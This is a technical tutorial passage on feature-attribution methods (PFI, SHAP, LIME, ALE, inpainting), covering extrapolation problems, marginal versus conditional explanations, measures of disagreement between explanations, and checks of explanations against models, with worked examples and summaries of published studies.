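Hiding part of an image can affect a classifier more by making the picture unnatural than by removing information. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) includes a photograph that a network classified as a freight car with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.39. Greying out areas of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop was probably a reaction to the unnatural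 picture rather than a sign that the background mattered more than the car.

### A copied feature

Suppose that x4 is now an exact copy of x1 and the outcome is y = x1. Two models fit these data perfectly:

- Model A is x1.
- Model B is (x1 + x4)/2.

Because x1 equals x4 in every real row, the models make the same predictions on real data, so no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them. The table gives the results for x1 first, then x4. The local results are for an instance with x1 = x4 = 1.

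| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| ICE, change in prediction from −1 to +1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME slopes, without binning | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SHAP, marginal replacement | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SHAP, conditional replacement | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| PFI, conditional replacement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The PFI of x1 is 2 in model A, as in the original example. In model B, a flipped value moves the prediction by 1 instead of 2, so the score is 0.5. Every flip caused by the shuffle makes x1 differ from x4, so both scores come entirely from rows that cannot occur.

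With conditional replacement, knowing either column reveals the other. The expected prediction is 0 when neither is known and 1 when either or both are. Whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.5. Conditional PFI replaces x1 with a value consistent with x4, and the only such value is the one already there, so the error doesn't change.

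The first four rows of the table correctly describe the models' formulas. If a software fault scrambled the x4 column after deployment, model A would be unaffected and model B's average error would rise to 0.5, as its PFI indicates.

The last two rows accurately describe how the columns relate to the predictions on real data, so they must be the same for both models, which agree on all real data. The SHAP values of 0.5 reflect that either column is enough to work out the prediction. The PFI of 0 means that neither column adds anything once the other is known, but an analyst who read it as "unimportant" and dropped both columns would lose all of the accuracy.

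Marginal results can also be arbitrarily large. The model 101·x1 − 100·x4 makes the same predictions as the other two on real rows, but its marginal SHAP values at this instance are 101 and −100.

Trained models can behave like this too. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston house prices. It explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the tax-rate column had a SHAP value of 448. One of the altered rows used to compute that value had a predicted price of −1,000. The SHAP values for highway access went as low as about −400, so large terms of opposite sign may be cancelling on real rows here as well.

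An analyst can detect this problem by plotting the model's predictions for the altered rows next to its predictions for the real ones. In the Boston regression, the predictions after shuffling one column had a long, heavy tail. That column's PFI was about 220, although always guessing the mean price would give an error of only about 84.

### Experiments on extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch's paper is the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, which they published with Zhou in 2021. They tested PFI on an outcome with known coefficients:

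y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

In one simulation, random forests, small neural networks and linear models were trained on 2,000 rows, with every feature drawn from the range 0 to 1. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5 for the forests and networks, although all five have the same coefficient. It also often ranked them above x9, which has a larger coefficient. For the linear models, the order remained correct.

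A simpler test showed why. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was correlated with x1 but had no effect. The data lay along a diagonal, with hardly any rows that combined a high x1 with a low x2. For such a row, each tree in a forest predicts an average from nearby data, which may be rows where both features are high or rows where both are low, depending on the tree's splits. The forest's prediction in this nearly empty corner therefore depended on x2, and shuffling x2 moved many rows into such corners.

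Neural networks failed differently. A hundred networks trained on such data varied much more in their predictions away from the diagonal than along it.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test. Their forests again exaggerated the importance of x1 and x2, but their neural networks, which fitted the data almost perfectly, gave scores close to those for independent features. On the Boston data, the forest's scores were the least affected among the three models. The type of model therefore does not reliably indicate whether extrapolation will distort the scores, and checking the predictions themselves is safer.

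### Explaining the model or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which assumes that features are independent. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that this assumption can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and developed a version that uses conditional expectations.

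Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation, marginal replacement, was correct and that the definition should be changed. They separate an applicant's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may influence one another, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. To find out what one input does, an analyst should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as in an experiment. Many papers call this approach "interventional".

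The paper's main example is model A with values of 0 and 1. Conditional SHAP gives credit to the copy, which the model never uses. The paper treats this as a clear failure and warns against "improving" the SHAP software with better conditional estimates.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where marginal SHAP came closer to the contributions they took as correct. This is weaker evidence because they defined the correct contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal replacement computes for a linear model.

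The strongest argument for conditional replacement is that it relies only on the model's behavior on the kinds of inputs it was trained and tested on. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If SHAP values for a real dog photograph are computed by blacking out pixels, they could largely reflect that tendency. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes that its experiments provide compelling evidence against explanations that use inputs unlike the training data, and offers two ways to estimate conditional values instead.

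In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the application. A refused loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. It should be true to the data for a biologist who is looking for the genes behind a drug response and cares little about any particular model.

The loan case used a logistic regression trained to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant's features were ranked by either marginal or conditional SHAP value, and up to ten of them were set to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a marginal SHAP value is the change from setting that feature to its average. It still shows that conditional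 values are a poor guide to which inputs would change the score.

The biological case used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values split credit between the genes the Lasso picked and the correlated genes it ignored.

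However, an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated features, gave similarly good results with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. To find real-world causes or markers, it may be easier to train a suitable model than to change the explanation method.

Conditional values can also reveal *proxies*, features that stand in for another feature. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it was correlated with features in the model. If x4 in model A recorded a protected characteristic, the bank could truthfully say that the formula never uses it, even though x4 alone predicts every score. An auditor would need both kinds of explanation to see this. Even both may not be enough, because a developer can build a model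 whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide which features determine its predictions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes this problem for Shapley values.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which accounts for features that cause other features. If income affects savings, for example, the method counts both the direct effect of income on the prediction and its indirect effect through savings. This suits questions about real changes in an applicant's life, but the analyst has to know which features cause which.

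Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for explaining a particular model's output, since an attribution to an input that the model ignores misleads someone asking what the model uses. But a marginal explanation is only as meaningful as the model's predictions on the altered rows, and most software doesn't report those predictions.

### Remedies and their costs

There are several ways to reduce or avoid off-distribution queries. For the copied feature, they give:

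| Remedy | Model A | Model B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group x1 with x4 | PFI 2, SHAP 1 | PFI 2, SHAP 1 | No scores within the group |
| Conditional sampling | PFI 0, 0 | PFI 0, 0 | A second model, of the features |
| Retraining without the feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | One training run per feature |
| Accumulated local effects, change from −1 to +1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | Needs closely spaced values to help |

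**Grouping** correlated features takes the least work. If an analyst shuffles x1 and x4 together, every altered row is still possible, and the score of 2 is correct for both models. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the Shapley values within each group of dependent features, which gives 1 for both models. The analyst has to choose the groups, which is difficult when every column is somewhat correlated with several others.

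*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter requirement. If one of two features is redundant, deleting its attribution should leave the same explanation as deleting the feature itself. Model B fails this requirement because deleting x4's share leaves x1 with 0.5, while x1 would get 1 if it were the only column. But there seems little reason to delete a redundant feature's share when the analyst can add it to the other feature's.

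**Conditional sampling** keeps the altered rows realistic but requires a model of how the features depend on one another. The simplest version shuffles a feature only among rows with similar values of the correlated features. With many correlated features, few rows are similar in all of them, so the groups have to be wide, and shuffling within them produces unrealistic rows again. xplainfi, by Burk and colleagues, includes a fast sampler that assumes normally distributed numerical features and a slower one, based on random forests, that also handles categorical features.

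Borgonovo and colleagues convert each column to normal scores, predict each score from the other columns, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, and convert the results back to the original scale. The replacement values therefore stay within the column's observed range. The method reproduces the features' joint distribution if the features depend on each other in the same way as normally distributed variables. On the Boston regression, it reduced the PFI of 220 to about 0.7.

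The other drawback of conditional importance is that it gives correlated features low scores even if the model uses them heavily. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that in a linear model with standard normal features, a feature with coefficient β and a correlation of ρ with one other feature has conditional importance proportional to β²·(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a coefficient of 1 gets 0.19, less than the 0.25 of an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5. Zhu and Apley regard this problem as no less serious than extrapolation.

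**Retraining without the feature** avoids altered rows. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, it ranked the features in the same order as conditional sampling, and it also lowered the scores of x1 and x2 when they were correlated. For hourly bicycle rentals, they used a variant that shuffles a column and then trains a new forest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, probably because other columns contain similar information.

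One recommended way to detect such substitutes is to remove features in pairs and retrain. Ten features form 45 pairs, so this is practical only for models that train quickly. Retraining also can't distinguish model A from model B, because it doesn't examine the original formula.

**Accumulated local effects** (ALE) replace the PDP's long moves along the grid with short ones. The analyst divides a feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of rows. For each row, the model predicts with the feature set to the lower and then the upper end of the row's own interval. The average difference in each interval is the local effect, and adding these up from left to right gives the curve:

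ALE_j(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) · Σ_i [f(z_k, x_i,−j) − f(z_k−1, x_i,−j)]

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the second runs over the n_k rows in interval k, which extends from z_{k−1} to z_k. Each row needs two predictions, so 1,000 rows need 2,000 predictions, compared with 20,000 for a PDP with 20 grid values.

If the loan amount has many values, ALE never evaluates the model on a small borrower with a huge loan. But in the example x1 has only two values, so ALE can only change it from −1 to +1 and gives the same answer as ICE. ALE also averages over rows, so its curve for x2 in x1 + 2·x2·x3 is as flat as the PDP.

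Zhu and Apley turn ALE into an importance score by accumulating the effects along many separate paths, so that interactions don't cancel. They report that its rankings are similar to those of PFI and Shapley methods when correlations are mild and more reliable when correlations are strong, and that it takes much less computation.

Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other ALE-based scores on the ten-feature test. The first gave values and rankings far from the ones they wanted. The second gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5 despite the correlation. This didn't match the conditional score they were aiming for, which is about five times lower for x1 and x2. But the result is correct if, as Zhu and Apley think, a feature's importance in an additive model should depend only on its own term.

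### Filling in images realistically

For images, an analyst can replace hidden regions with plausible content from a generative model, which is known as *inpainting*. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the birds from 1,000 photographs and tested whether a classifier still named the right species. It did for 26.4% of the images when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out, and 8.9% when they inpainted it. A classifier can still recognise a greyed-out bird by its outline.

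Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, compared ordinary LIME with an earlier version that uses inpainting and with their own, which uses a newer inpainting model called LaMa. They measured how far the altered images were from real ones in a network's internal features, so lower scores mean more realistic images. Ordinary LIME scored 30.5, the older inpainting version 56.5 and the LaMa version 6.7. Poor inpainting can therefore produce less realistic images than the flat colour used in ordinary LIME.

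Even a good inpainter can restore what the analyst wanted to remove. In one photograph, LaMa redrew three rose hips from traces left at the edges of the mask. Widening the mask by a few pixels prevented this. Large gaps are also a problem. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that a diffusion model often adds another object when it fills more than half of an image.

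Inpainting is also a form of conditional replacement and has the same drawback. If the analyst hides the grass from a classifier that uses it to detect cows, the inpainter will probably draw more grass, the score will barely change, and the explanation will not show that the classifier relies on grass. A grey patch would reveal this, but the network may react to the patch itself, so it is useful to compare the maps produced by the two methods.

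Inpainting takes a moderate amount of computation. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so inpainting the 1,000 samples for one LIME explanation would take over three minutes. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a method for RISE that needs less computation. It keeps the ordinary masks but gives less weight to masked images that look unlike the training data. This weighting may favour masks that hide very little.

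## Measuring and diagnosing disagreement between explanations

Two explanations of the same prediction rarely give identical numbers, so an analyst needs a way to measure how much they differ before asking why. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement and used the answers to define six measures.

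Suppose a lender has two explanations of one applicant's score, where tenure means years in the current job:

| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | 1 | +0.20 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Age | +0.10 | 3 | +0.02 | 4 |
| Tenure | +0.05 | 4 | −0.15 | 3 |

The ranks go by size and ignore the sign.

### Six measures of agreement

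Four of the measures look at the k highest-ranked features in each explanation. Each one counts features and divides by k:

- Feature agreement counts the features that appear in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts the shared features that also have the same sign.
- Rank agreement counts the shared features that also have the same rank.
- Signed rank agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign and the same rank.

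The other two measures use any set of features the analyst chooses, including all of them. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6·Σd²/(n·(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

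With k = 3, the list for A is income, debt and age, and the list for B is debt, income and tenure.

| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Income and debt are in both lists | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | Both have matching signs | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Income and debt swap places | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | No rank matches | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Income–debt and age–tenure are reversed, the other four pairs match | 4/6 |
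| Rank correlation | Every rank differs by 1, so 1 − 6·4/(4·15) | 0.6 |

The choice of k matters a lot here. Feature agreement is 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2, 2/3 at k = 3 and 1 again at k = 4. Sign agreement at k = 3 also doesn't reflect tenure's opposite signs, because tenure isn't among the top three features in A.

A score also means little without the value expected by chance. Two lists of three features chosen from the same four always share at least two, so the 2/3 above is the lowest possible feature agreement. For n features, random rankings average k/n on feature agreement (3/4 here), 1/n on rank agreement, 1/2 on pairwise rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. Reporting these values next to the measured ones would make sense.

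The six measures use the sizes of the attributions only to rank them. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought values from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

### The 2022 study

The 25 interviewees worked for technology and financial companies in the United States, and all of them used local explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the explanations disagree in some way. They typically looked at the top five to ten features. Nineteen paid attention to the features' signs, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the order of particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score. Because all the interviewees already relied on these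 methods, the figures are weak evidence about data scientists in general.

Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. The gradient-based methods, which use the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, and integrated gradients.

| Data | Model | Features | Result |
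|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 defendants | Neural network | 7 columns | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Neural network and logistic regression | 20 columns | Lower rank agreement than on COMPAS |
| AG News, 7,600 test sentences | LSTM, a network for sequences | Words | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs, with k = 11 |
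| PASCAL VOC, 1,449 photographs | ResNet-18 | Segments | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| PASCAL VOC, 1,449 photographs | ResNet-18 | Pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Sampling noise probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. On COMPAS, they gave KernelSHAP all 128 coalitions of the seven features.

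Chance explains some of the agreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. On COMPAS they used k = 5, and any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. Feature agreement therefore couldn't fall below 0.6 and would average 0.71 for random rankings, so the somewhat higher values they found are weak evidence of real agreement. The rank agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20, which may account for part of the gap between COMPAS and the credit data. Krishna and colleagues also suggest the larger number of features as a possible reason for the gap.

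On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return each feature's weight, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline return the weight multiplied by the feature's value. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably because the two pairs correctly measured different quantities.

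On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement, which is a stricter measure, of 0.82. Both methods scored the same segments, which came with the dataset. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely an image is divided. That is plausible, but the near-zero correlation for single pixels came from other methods, so the difference could be due to the methods, the finer division, or both.

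### How users chose between explanations

In the last part of the study, 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both numbers) compared explanations of the COMPAS network. About half were academics and half worked in industry. Each person rated how much the explanations in each of five pairs agreed. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed best. Even so, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree".

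The participants then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it and gradient times input in 7%. In 38% of all cases, they answered that it depends. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. In a further 23% of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

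Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these. LIME's list of header words for the newsgroup classifier was useful because nobody expected the model to rely on them, and an analyst who trusted intuition would have discarded the list. One participant gave the much better answer that the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with a baseline or an account of the model's behavior close to the instance.

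Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. The question was about daily work, and they analysed answers only from the 14 participants who had met disagreements there, so the 86% is 12 people. Seven of them had personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the best-documented package, and five had no way of deciding. The other two participants suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The interviews and the survey support similar conclusions, but neither can support a precise percentage.

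### Students, patients and mammograms

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network for each of five online courses to predict whether students would pass. They explained the predictions for 100 students per course using LIME, KernelSHAP, permutation sampling for SHAP, and two methods based on counterfactuals (altered inputs that show what would change or preserve a prediction). When they plotted the average scores, the points clustered by explanation method, not by course. An instructor's conclusions about why students fail would therefore have depended more on the explanation method than on the course.

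The study included two methods that estimate the same quantity, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, so the distance between them indicates how much the estimates vary for technical reasons. That distance was small in every course, while LIME was far from all the other methods. In one ten-week course, LIME assigned all the importance to the second half, while one of the counterfactual methods found important behavior in the first week. Swamy and colleagues attribute LIME's distance from the other methods to the small set of features it selected. The network for that course had 420 inputs (42 measures of behavior for each of ten weeks), and the LIME package keeps only ten features by default, so this default might explain part of the distance.

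Consulting experts doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement between explanations. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, reports that experienced educators found the explanations useful for deciding what to do but disagreed about which ones to trust. She responded by moving to models that are interpretable by design.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) studied a model that uses over 200 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint as the most important group of features, while SHAP ranked demographic features first. A hospital checking the model for bias could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which method it used. A ranking of groups also depends on whether the analyst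 adds or averages the scores within each group, because adding favours large groups.

Rafferty's undergraduate project, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Breast Tumour Classification* (2022), applied LIME, RISE and SHAP to a network that classified tumours in mammograms as benign or malignant with 96% accuracy. On the same images, each pair of methods shared an average of only 20–30% of their most important pixels, and their rankings of the pixels had almost no overlap. A radiologist didn't agree with any of the three methods' explanations.

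This result is less damning than it looks, because the comparison is hard to pass. RISE scores individual pixels, whereas LIME and SHAP scored whole segments here, so all the pixels in a segment get the same score and their order is arbitrary. The overlap also has to be compared with chance. If the lists each covered a tenth of the image, random lists would share 10% of their pixels on average. The radiologist can judge whether the maps match the medical evidence, but the network may not have used that evidence. Rafferty concludes that off-the-shelf methods are not suitable for this task. That seems a reasonable precaution, although the results don't show which of the three methods, if any, described the network correctly.

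### Start with the noise

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating disagreements. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output in the same feature units, then compares how they fill in absent features and from which background. The analyst then estimates each method's error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples, and reports a real disagreement only if all these checks pass. It seems better to do the error check first, because it requires no knowledge of how the methods differ and may show that there is nothing to explain.

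The simplest check is to run each method about ten times with different seeds and measure how well runs of the same method agree. If two methods agree about as well as two runs of either one, there is no evidence that they differ.

When LIME explains the example model at the default width, x1 comes first and noise decides the order of x2 and x3. Two runs put x2 and x3 in the same order half of the time, which gives a rank agreement of 1 at k = 3, and in opposite orders the other half, which gives 1/3. An analyst who found a rank agreement of 1/3 between LIME and another method would therefore have learned nothing about the other method.

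For SHAP, repeated runs should draw new background rows as well as new coalitions. Otherwise the runs all share the same error from the background sample, and the noise looks smaller than it is.

### An experiment with binned ages

Patel used repeated runs in this way to study binning, a common preprocessing step. Patel trained the random forest for census incomes on exact ages, froze it, and then replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of a bin. The ages were divided into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people.

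Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain a model's predictions for the same 120 people, with exact ages and with binned ages. Patel measured how much binning changed the attribution of age, and divided this by the typical change between two runs on exact ages. A ratio above 1 means binning changed the attribution more than rerunning the method typically did.

| Bins | KernelSHAP: change relative to noise | LIME: change relative to noise | People whose predicted class changed |
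|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's changes exceeded its noise in all six cases, but LIME's did in only two. Without comparing the changes to the noise, an analyst would have reported an effect on LIME in every case. But a change smaller than the noise doesn't prove that binning had no effect, because Patel used the same random samples for the exact and binned ages, which removes much of the noise from that difference, while the reruns used different samples.

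Binning ages barely changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation between explanations with exact and binned ages was at least 0.979 in every case, and the top three features were typically the same. By comparison, two LIME runs on exact ages had a median rank correlation of only 0.944. But with three equal-width bins, age's share of the total KernelSHAP attribution typically changed by about five percentage points. The six agreement measures would miss most of this change because they compare ranks and signs. Attribution sizes are also worth comparing when both explanations come from the same method and have the same units.

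The predictions were an equally poor guide to whether the attributions had changed. Depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of people had a change in KernelSHAP's attribution larger than 95% of the changes from noise, even though their predicted class stayed the same.

With three equal-width age bins, the forest receives an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. Patel shows that KernelSHAP then returns exactly what it would return for the original forest if the person and the background rows really had the binned ages. A 40-year-old therefore gets an explanation that is correct for an input with age 29, so the result does not show that KernelSHAP is unstable.

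Why LIME responded less is unclear. It fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them out, or its noise may hide a real effect. SHAP values also have to add up to the change in the prediction, while LIME can absorb such a change in its intercept. Patel's design can't distinguish between these possible causes. The experiment also covers only one column of one dataset and one forest, so the ratios shouldn't be applied elsewhere.

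### Check that both explain the same thing

If the difference is larger than the noise, the analyst should next check whether both explanations concern the same output. In a model with two classes, the probabilities of a good and a bad risk add up to 1, so explaining the wrong class reverses the sign of every SHAP value without changing the ranks. A rank agreement of 1 with a sign agreement of 0 is a strong hint that the two explanations concern opposite classes. One person Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Checking the class would be a sensible first step in such a case.

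The feature units also have to match. Patel's forest received 106 columns because the software gave each category, such as an occupation, its own column. Running the explainers on those columns would have produced 15 attributions for occupation alone. Patel instead ran them on the 12 original columns. An analyst who already has SHAP values for the separate columns can add up the ones for occupation and rank the total against age. To compare a RISE map with LIME, the analyst can average the map within each of LIME's segments. LIME's default output for binned ages also isn't comparable with SHAP values for exact ages.

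The background and the scale of the numbers come next. Suppose that explanation A at the start of this section lists slopes per standard deviation, as LIME can, and explanation B lists SHAP values. If the model is linear and the background is the whole dataset, each SHAP value is the slope times the number of standard deviations by which the applicant differs from the mean:

| Feature | Slope (A) | Applicant's distance from the mean | SHAP value (B) |
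|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| Debt | −0.30 | +1.67 | −0.50 |
| Age | +0.10 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| Tenure | +0.05 | −3 | −0.15 |

Both explanations could then be exactly right about the same model. A longer tenure raises the score, and this applicant's unusually short tenure lowered it. The rank agreement of 0 would not be evidence against either method.

An analyst can make these checks only if both explanations come with enough detail. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for this purpose, and illustrate it with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model:

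| What to report | Entry in the credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| Feature units | The table's 14 columns |
| Background | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| How absent features get values | Marginal replacement |
| Sampling design | None, TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
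| Approximation error and seeds | No sampling error |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised |
| Faithfulness or stability | A measured error of 0.012 in predicting how the output responds to noise |
| Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The first five items and the seventh matter most for diagnosing a disagreement. The entry "no sampling error" overstates TreeSHAP's precision. The calculation is exact for the 1,000 background rows, but another 1,000 rows would give slightly different values. On the example model, drawing 1,000 rows at random would typically move the attribution of x2 by about 0.05. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal.

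### What remains

A difference that remains after these checks comes from the methods, and the analyst can look for its source by changing one setting at a time. On the example instance, LIME at its default width gives slopes of 1, 0.62, 0.62 and 0, while SHAP gives 1, 1, 1 and 0. Both explain the same output and use the same four columns. Their scales also match, because every feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instance lies one standard deviation above each mean. With 5,000 samples, LIME's noise is far too small to explain the gap between 0.62 and 1.

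If the analyst reruns LIME with a kernel width of 1 instead of 1.5, the slopes become 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the kernel width alone can account for the difference. This doesn't make 1 the right width, since LIME would rank x2 and x3 above x1 at a width of 0.5, and matching another method doesn't prove that an explanation is correct.

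## Testing an explanation against the model

Two explanations can agree because both are right or because they share a fault. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on unrealistic rows, so odd predictions on those rows can distort both explanations in the same way. An analyst therefore needs at least one check that isn't another explanation. The analyst can compare the explanation with a known answer, with the model's predictions on other inputs, or with damaged copies of the explanation. The analyst can also repeat the explanation under slightly different conditions or test whether it helps people make better decisions.

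### Models with a known answer

The most direct test is to explain a model whose workings the analyst already knows. The example model f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 does not use x4, so a method that finds an effect for x4 has failed.

These tests catch software errors that are hard to notice on real data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that, for regression models, the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs, and that the obvious copy to read is the wrong one. They now test their code on a model whose output rises with one feature and check that LIME's coefficient for that feature is positive. This check takes minutes and seems worth doing before any serious use.

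A method's output must be compared with the known answer for the quantity that method estimates. For x2 at (1, 1, 1, 1), the correct value is 1 for SHAP with all rows as background and 4 for the change along the ICE curve, so it would be a mistake to mark SHAP wrong for not returning 4.

Researchers who train a model on simulated data know how the data were generated but not exactly what the model learned. Sengupta and colleagues trained a small neural network on data with five variables of known causal importance. Two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, ranked the variables nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.894. If the rankings had been wrong, the cause could have been the network rather than the methods. Success on five variables is also little evidence that the methods would work on a model with hundreds of correlated columns.

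### Predicting the model from the explanation

Real models have no known answer, but an analyst can still check whether an explanation predicts what the model does. Selbæk and Hammer turn each explanation into a predictor and measure how well it reproduces the model's predictions on rows not used to produce the explanation.

For PDPs and accumulated local effects (ALE), they shift each feature's curve so that it averages zero, read it at the row's value, and add up the readings:

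g(x) = mean prediction + Σ c_j(x_j)

Here c_j is the shifted curve for feature j. The score is the R² between g and the model's predictions, which is negative if g does worse than always guessing the mean prediction. The overall level is the only fitted parameter in g. This matters because a flexible learner trained on the curves could compensate for errors in a poor explanation and give it a good score.

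SHAP and LIME explain one row at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer combine attributions from many training rows into a curve. They sort the rows into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the attributions in each bin, and join the averages. For LIME, they first multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean, which puts the results on the same scale as SHAP values.

A simpler test, which predicts a new row by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby rows, can't show whether SHAP's attributions to individual features are right. A row's total always equals its prediction minus the mean prediction, so invented attributions with the same totals would score just as well.

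### The score for the example model

The PDP of x1 in the example model runs from −1 to 1, and the PDPs of the other three features are flat at 0. The mean prediction is also 0, so adding up the curves gives g(x) = x1. The part of the model it misses is 2·x2·x3, which has a variance of 4, while the predictions have a variance of 5:

R² = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves approximates the model better than the sum of the PDPs. Therefore, no other set of such curves can score above 0.2 here.

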